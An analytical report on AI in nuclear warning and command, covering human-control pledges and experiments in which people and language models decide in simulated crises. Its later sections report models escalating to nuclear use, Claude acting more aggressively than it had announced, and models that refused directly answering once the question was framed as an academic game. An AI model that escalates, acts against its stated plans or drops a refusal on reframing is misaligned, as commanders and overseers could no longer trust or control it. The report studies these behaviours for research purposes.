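Software can also narrow the choice. A program that ranks options by how many enemy missiles they destroy before the deadline will put waiting last, because waiting destroys none. The president could still choose to wait, but would have to reject every recommendation on the screen. Hays proposes displays that show the consequences of several courses of action, including diplomatic ones, instead of prompting for a yes or no.

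Hruby and Miller cite research suggesting that people tend to distrust a new system at first and later trust it too much. If warning officers behaved this way, they would check the program carefully in its first years, which would use up most of the time it saved. It would save the most time after they had stopped checking it.

These writers all oppose giving AI the decision to launch, and all see some benefits in using it elsewhere. They disagree about whether faster analysis would leave people with more time to decide. Hruby and Miller's favourable verdict assumes that a government keeps its existing checks and plans, so people gain time. Hays, Shanahan and SIPRI expect the pressure for speed to use that time up. Hruby and Miller drop their assumption when they discuss AI combined with new sensor networks. In that case they expect rivals to build new weapons or plan to launch earlier, and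 they are nearly as worried as the others.

None of the four works tests the assumption. The planners at Minab used the time they saved to strike more targets, but the comparison is loose because a warning centre does not choose how many attacks to assess. The history of launch on warning is a closer comparison. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet plans once Soviet warning systems improved, as the sceptics would predict, although Podvig disputes that the Soviet Union adopted it at all. A government could also make the optimistic assumption true by deciding in advance that software may speed up the analysis but never replace the radar check.

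### How conventional AI reaches nuclear decisions

Even if AI were kept out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) altogether, a faster conventional war could still leave a nuclear leader with less time to decide. SIPRI's main argument is that conventional forces are entangled with nuclear ones, since the two may share missiles, command posts or satellites.

In an invented case, country B has 20 mobile nuclear launchers, and its leaders believe they need at least 10 to deter an attack. Country A starts a conventional war and, using human analysts, finds and destroys 2 launchers a day. B's leaders have 5 days before they fall to 10. If A's targeting software raises the rate to 8 a day, they have 30 hours. They lose nearly four days in which they could have arranged a ceasefire, and they have a stronger reason to use the launchers while they still can. This happens even though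 A has used no nuclear weapons and neither country has AI in its NC3.

AI may reduce the time leaders have to decide even before a war begins. Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably track a state's mobile launchers or submarines, that state would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate and might be tempted to strike first. Hruby and Miller write that there are still many technical obstacles to finding submarines, and they consider mobile launchers the more pressing concern, especially for China and North Korea, which rely on them to survive an attack. Such countries might respond by planning to launch on warning or by building more missiles.

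A large number of strikes makes the attacker's intentions harder to judge. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. If a nuclear-armed country came under an attack of that size, its leaders would need to know within hours, or minutes, whether the attacker was targeting their missile forces. Damaged communications and dead commanders might result from a conventional air campaign or from preparations for a nuclear strike.

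Equipment shared by nuclear and conventional forces adds to the confusion. American early-warning satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones and can trigger missile defences. An enemy might therefore attack them to protect its conventional missiles, and the United States would lose part of its nuclear warning. SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both kinds of weapon. The victim might respond as if the attacker were trying to disable its nuclear forces.

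Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads. Hruby and Miller suggest that AI with advanced sensors might tell the two apart in flight. That seems optimistic for missiles like these, because AI can only use differences that the sensors detect, and the same type of missile may look alike with either warhead until it explodes.

Shanahan thinks large language models outside NC3 pose a more immediate risk than their distance from nuclear weapons suggests, because their summaries may feed into assessments that nuclear planners use. An analyst might ask a model to summarise 200 reports about a Russian exercise, and the summary might leave out that the exercise takes place every year. If two agencies then used the summary, their assessments would look like independent confirmation that something unusual was happening. The president could follow every rule about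 human control and still base a decision on these misleading assessments.

Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort, and a leader would at least know what to ask about. He points out that there may be no time to ask in a crisis, so he also wants governments to map AI's influence on such assessments beforehand. That is a large task because the US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, not counting the conventional networks connected to them.

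The two sides may also disagree about whether a system is defensive. Luba Zatsepina, who studies nuclear strategy, argues that Russia and the United States understand deterrence differently. If so, each may misjudge how the other will see a new use of AI. Hruby and Miller give a fitting example, in which the United States builds a network of satellites to track hypersonic missiles and uses AI to analyse the data. Washington would see a system that gives its president more warning. Moscow, which says it built the missiles to get past American defences, would see a step towards shooting them down. Russia might then rely on other weapons, such as its nuclear torpedo, and the United States would lose the extra warning time unless it built new sensors to find them.

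### What the pledges of human control cover

By SIPRI's count, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly promised to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promises differ in what they cover besides the order to use the weapons.

In a joint paper at the United Nations in 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" a decision could include warning and advice. But the paper doesn't define "critical", so a government could say that a program that filters satellite data is merely helpful. The paper also doesn't mention AI. Shanahan points out that similar words appeared in a draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI but not in the final version, which doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

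In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement mattered because China had not previously made a clear public commitment of this kind. It is not binding, and it does not cover the information used to make that decision.

Congress's policy statement in Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 says that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle that carrying out a president's order requires "positive human actions". All three concern what happens at the weapons or after the president has decided. General Cotton went further in his testimony the following March, promising a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as to executing it.

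| Pledge | Decision or order to launch | Warning and advice | Minimum time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and US, 2022 | Covered | Covered if "critical" | None |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Covered | Not covered | None |
| Section 1638, US law | Execution of the order covered | Not covered | None |
| Cotton's testimony, 2025 | Covered | Covered if "critical" | None |

A president who had 30 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would satisfy all of these pledges on the launch decision. The American "dead hand" proposal would be harder to reconcile with them, because software would apply a choice the president had made months earlier.

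### The meetings of autumn 2026

The United States and China returned to the subject in September, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", which is why American officials now refer to "SI".

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026), published by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, quotes him as adding that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

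The two halves of Bessent's account differ in scope. A commitment to involve people in any military decision would cover a single shot by a Patriot battery, but a ban on autonomy in major actions might not. A nuclear launch is surely a major action, and changing the alert level of missile forces or launching a conventional strike on a command post might also be one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

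VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account is more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asks both countries to work together against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it always remains under human control. He may have meant weapons, but his words apply equally to civilian AI such as chatbots.

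Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. He thought that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations if no rules defined which decisions people must make. He also said that concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war were still lacking, and that governments should work on them before such an error occurs.

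In a separate declaration that day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. The dialogue could cover AI in warning systems, where a mistake by any one of the three countries could harm the others.

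Any agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't see whether a program in a warning centre has replaced an analyst, and no government would show a rival its missile-detection software. It would be more realistic for each country to promise that it will never order a launch based on a single system's output, and that people will first compare data from two kinds of sensor. Other countries could not verify this either, but officers trained under such a rule would at least know that they were expected to wait for the second sensor.

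## Experiments on people and AI models deciding in a crisis

Governments that promise human control assume that people will still use it well when software does part of the work. Experiments only partly support this assumption. In one set of simulations, professionals became hesitant when an AI system held authority. In another experiment, students and cadets sometimes abandoned a correct answer because an algorithm disagreed. Other researchers have left people out and put language models in charge of simulated nuclear-armed states. Those studies test how a model decides when it is in command, so they don't show how a president would decide with a model's advice.

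### When an AI system holds authority

Christopher Whyte, a security researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals for an article called "Bolts from the blue". According to a summary from the university's Wilder School, he compared three conditions: no AI, AI as a decision aid, and AI with the authority to decide by itself.

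People using the decision aid behaved much as they do in a traditional crisis. When the AI was in charge of several parts of the response, they hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. The summary omits the number of participants, the size of any effect and how long people hesitated.

Whyte attributes this to the uncertainties that a new tool brings all at once, about what it can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible. Asking for intelligence helps only with the first uncertainty. A new satellite image might show whether the AI has read the situation correctly, but an officer still wouldn't know whether he may overrule the system or who will take the blame if it is wrong.

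This weakens the claim that delegation always speeds up decisions. Suppose a navy lets software jam any drone that approaches its ships. The jamming takes a second, but the admiral still has to decide whether to warn the other side, move the ships or switch the software off. If he is unsure what the software will do next, he may take longer over those decisions than if he had ordered the jamming himself. The delay does little harm if the incident ends with the jamming, but in a crisis that lasts several days, his decisions could lag further and further behind his ships' actions.

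Hesitation can also be useful. An officer who asks for more intelligence before reporting a missile attack may prevent a disaster, but may cause one if the missile is a minute away. We can't tell whether hesitation was useful or harmful if we know only that people hesitated.

*Artificial intelligence and the great machine problem* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with national security decision-makers from across the United States. Participants became wary of overstepping and unwilling to be assertive when they saw AI shaping key developments, but not when AI was absent or gave human analysts limited help. The effect depended on how much training participants had, whereas Whyte concludes that exposure to a technology is not enough to prevent it. The two findings are compatible if the training taught people what they were allowed to do with the system, since they would not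 learn that just from seeing it.

The VCU Wilder School also describes a simulation of interference by a foreign government, for which Whyte recruited almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals in the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia. Whyte worried that AI could change how professionals see their own abilities, and that the usual advice for countering bias might then stop working.

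### Friend or foe in ten seconds

People deciding in a crisis may hesitate, but they may also agree too easily with a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people follow a machine in a military task. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

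In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions said the adviser had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn studied 9,000 people in nine countries. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm. Those with a little more knowledge trusted it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. An army that gives its staff a short introductory course on a new system might therefore make wary users overconfident.

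The upper end of the curve is less certain because few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the study's AI knowledge questions correctly, though the measure of AI background also counted practical experience and familiarity.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study aged 25 or under who had attended university.

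| Measure | Young civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, only in rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Algorithm aversion", share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets gave in to bad advice less than half as often as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think military education and teaching about AI probably helped, though they say they can't prove it. Differences in skill may also explain the gap. The civilians scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would produce on a task with two possible answers. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to take advice, especially from an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively. The cadets were better at the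 task, so they needed less help. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, so skill may not be the whole explanation.

The figures for algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice, are probably too high. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of rounds, so about 1,580 easier rounds should have included advice. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, close to that total, so it seems to include rounds in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Keeping a correct answer that the AI has confirmed is not a rejection of its advice.

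The cadets were more likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was not (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference. The cadets' attention to testing is encouraging, provided that a real army tells its officers honestly how well a system has performed.

The experiment may still understate automation bias in a command post. About half of the advice was wrong, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has watched a system get thousands of cases right has more reason to stop checking. The experiment also covered only errors in which people follow bad advice, so it could not measure how often they miss a threat because the machine raised no alarm.

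The paper cites the USS Vincennes as a real case of algorithm aversion, saying that the crew rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of the airliner as civilian. This overstates what Aegis did, since it could not identify aircraft types.

### The missing test of time

The aircraft experiment varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so a participant who did worse with 7 seconds than with 10 might have needed more time or might have been unable to see the tail. "Bolts from the blue" compared different roles for AI but not different amounts of time. None of these experiments shows how many more mistakes the same people make with the same machine when they have less time, so they are weak evidence on whether the minutes saved by software improve a commander's decision.

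A better experiment would give officers identical warnings and vary only the deadline, both with and without software. If a shorter deadline doubled the share of people who follow wrong advice, from 8% to 16%, the experiment would need about 260 decisions with wrong advice at each time limit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The West Point study collected 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the AI was wrong in about half of them. Splitting those 258 or so rounds between two time limits would have left about half the number needed at each. The real requirement is higher, because several decisions by one person are less informative than the same number by different people.

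### Language models as leaders

Language models are much easier to use as experimental subjects than officers are. According to Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, two studies from 2024 set the pattern for this research. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China.

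That comparison doesn't always give the same result. *Artificial Instinct*, from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a simulated conflict in the Taiwan Strait in which the people consistently escalated, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

Payne, who works at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all. A turn went as follows:

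1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different.
4. Both actions took effect at once. Occasionally the simulation replaced one with something more violent, to represent an accident, and told only the side responsible.

The models chose from 30 verbal descriptions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these on a scale the models did not see. The first use of tactical nuclear weapons scored 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

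At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents, after choosing slightly less extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

In games between two AI models, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. People might react differently, and these games can't show how. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems can make a nuclear threat more credible because they reduce human control over it. That would give a government a reason to delegate other than saving time.

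The models' announcements also did not reliably predict their actions. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At higher levels, Claude usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. A commander who had put such a model in charge could not rely on its stated plan when deciding whether to intervene.

### What the deadlines changed

Twelve of Payne's games had a fixed final turn, and nine were open-ended. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups. The wins in this table exclude games that models played against themselves.

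| Result | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Wins, GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Wins, Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's highest escalation in a game (median) | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

In one deadline game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 18 it announced an escalation but did much less than it had announced. Gemini expected a conventional offensive next, but on turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned the campaign into all-out war.

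The difference is unlikely to be due to luck. The percentages imply that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 1 of its 6 open-ended appearances and in all 8 with a deadline, counting both sides when it played itself. If those nine cases had been spread at random across the 14 appearances, the chance of one or fewer falling in the open-ended group would be about 0.3%.

The deadline may still not be the cause, because Payne set deadlines only in particular scenarios. The games with deadlines were about scarce resources, a military standoff, fear of a first strike and the survival of a regime, while the open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power. A leader who fears a first strike or an overthrow has reason to escalate with or without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, though he thinks the models'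 consistent behaviour across scenarios points to the deadlines. Running every scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

Even then, these deadlines would provide little evidence about decision time, because they fixed the turn on which the game ended but did not give the models less time to think before each move. GPT-5.2 resembled a government that believes its last chance is about to pass, as several governments did in July 1914. Payne's game does not reproduce the problem of a president who has six minutes to interpret a missile warning.

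Payne published his code, so other researchers could repeat the games with newer models. No such rerun seems to have appeared yet.

### Asking the same question again

The largest recent test covers some later versions from the same companies, though not in Payne's game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models:

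- Claude Sonnet 4.5
- DeepSeek-V3.2
- ERNIE 4.5
- Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview
- GLM-4.7
- GPT-5.2
- Llama 4 Maverick
- Qwen3-235B

International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences to increase the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Every model answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

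In the scenarios about escalation, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose actual use as often as 2% of the time. Nuclear weapons were used far more often in Payne's games, partly because a game offers many chances to use them. If a model has a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, its chance of doing so at some point in a 16-turn game, about Payne's average, is:

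1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 28%

Payne's models did so in 64% to 86% of their appearances, so the number of turns explains only part of the gap. The rest may come from the longer story, the presence of an opponent or the prospect of losing.

All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. GLM and DeepSeek, which chose nuclear options most often, were also the least consistent. Yet Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

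The added sentences are a cleaner test of pressure than Payne's deadlines, because the rest of the scenario stayed the same. One version said the state's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. It increased the choice of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the models may have been responding to the danger or to the suggestion of a strike.

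The choice of country mattered more. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some threaten early use. The difference could still cause problems in training, because officers would practise against an unrealistic opponent if a model threatened nuclear attack more readily than the real government would. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO exercise, set in the Arctic, that tested whether AI could play a realistic adversary in a conflict with Russia.

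*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models play the same game between two fictional countries in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike, but all nine responded once the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game. A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse in another.

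### Which results hold up

No one in these experiments was in danger or could start a war. The cadets took part for bonus points worth 0.1% of their course. People in real danger might check a machine more carefully or depend on it more, and the aircraft task can't show which.

The direction of Whyte's result probably holds despite this objection. His participants were professionals, and the similar finding among homeland security decision-makers makes it less likely that one scenario produced the result. But it may not last once people are familiar with a system. The Patriot crews of 2003 had operated theirs for years and trusted it too much.

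The exact rates of automation bias don't carry over to a command post, because the participants were cadets and members of the public, and many of the civilians were probably guessing. The finding more likely to carry over is that reliance on a machine varies with people's experience and, at least among the cadets, with what they have heard about its testing, both of which an army can influence.

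The rates of nuclear use in the language-model games are the least reliable numbers, because the scripts encouraged escalation. Claude explained one nuclear threat by citing its "role as aggressor" and an instruction that the opportunity might not come again. In the game that compared languages, only one side had nuclear weapons and launching them won the game, so a model that launched may just have been playing well. Rankings also don't carry over from one study and model version to another. Claude Sonnet 4 threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games, more than either rival, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in the benchmark's escalation scenarios. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players for *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* and answered that question with "We Don't Know".

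Prompt sensitivity makes all of these rates less reliable, but it is also the best-supported finding about the models, since Jensen and colleagues repeated identical prompts thousands of times. It matters for a headquarters that uses a model only as an adviser. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when staff ask a particular question. If they ask once, there is an 80% chance they won't see that recommendation. If they ask five times, there is a 67% chance they will see it at least once. The extra queries take little time, but the staff then have to work out why the answers differ and which one to give the commander.
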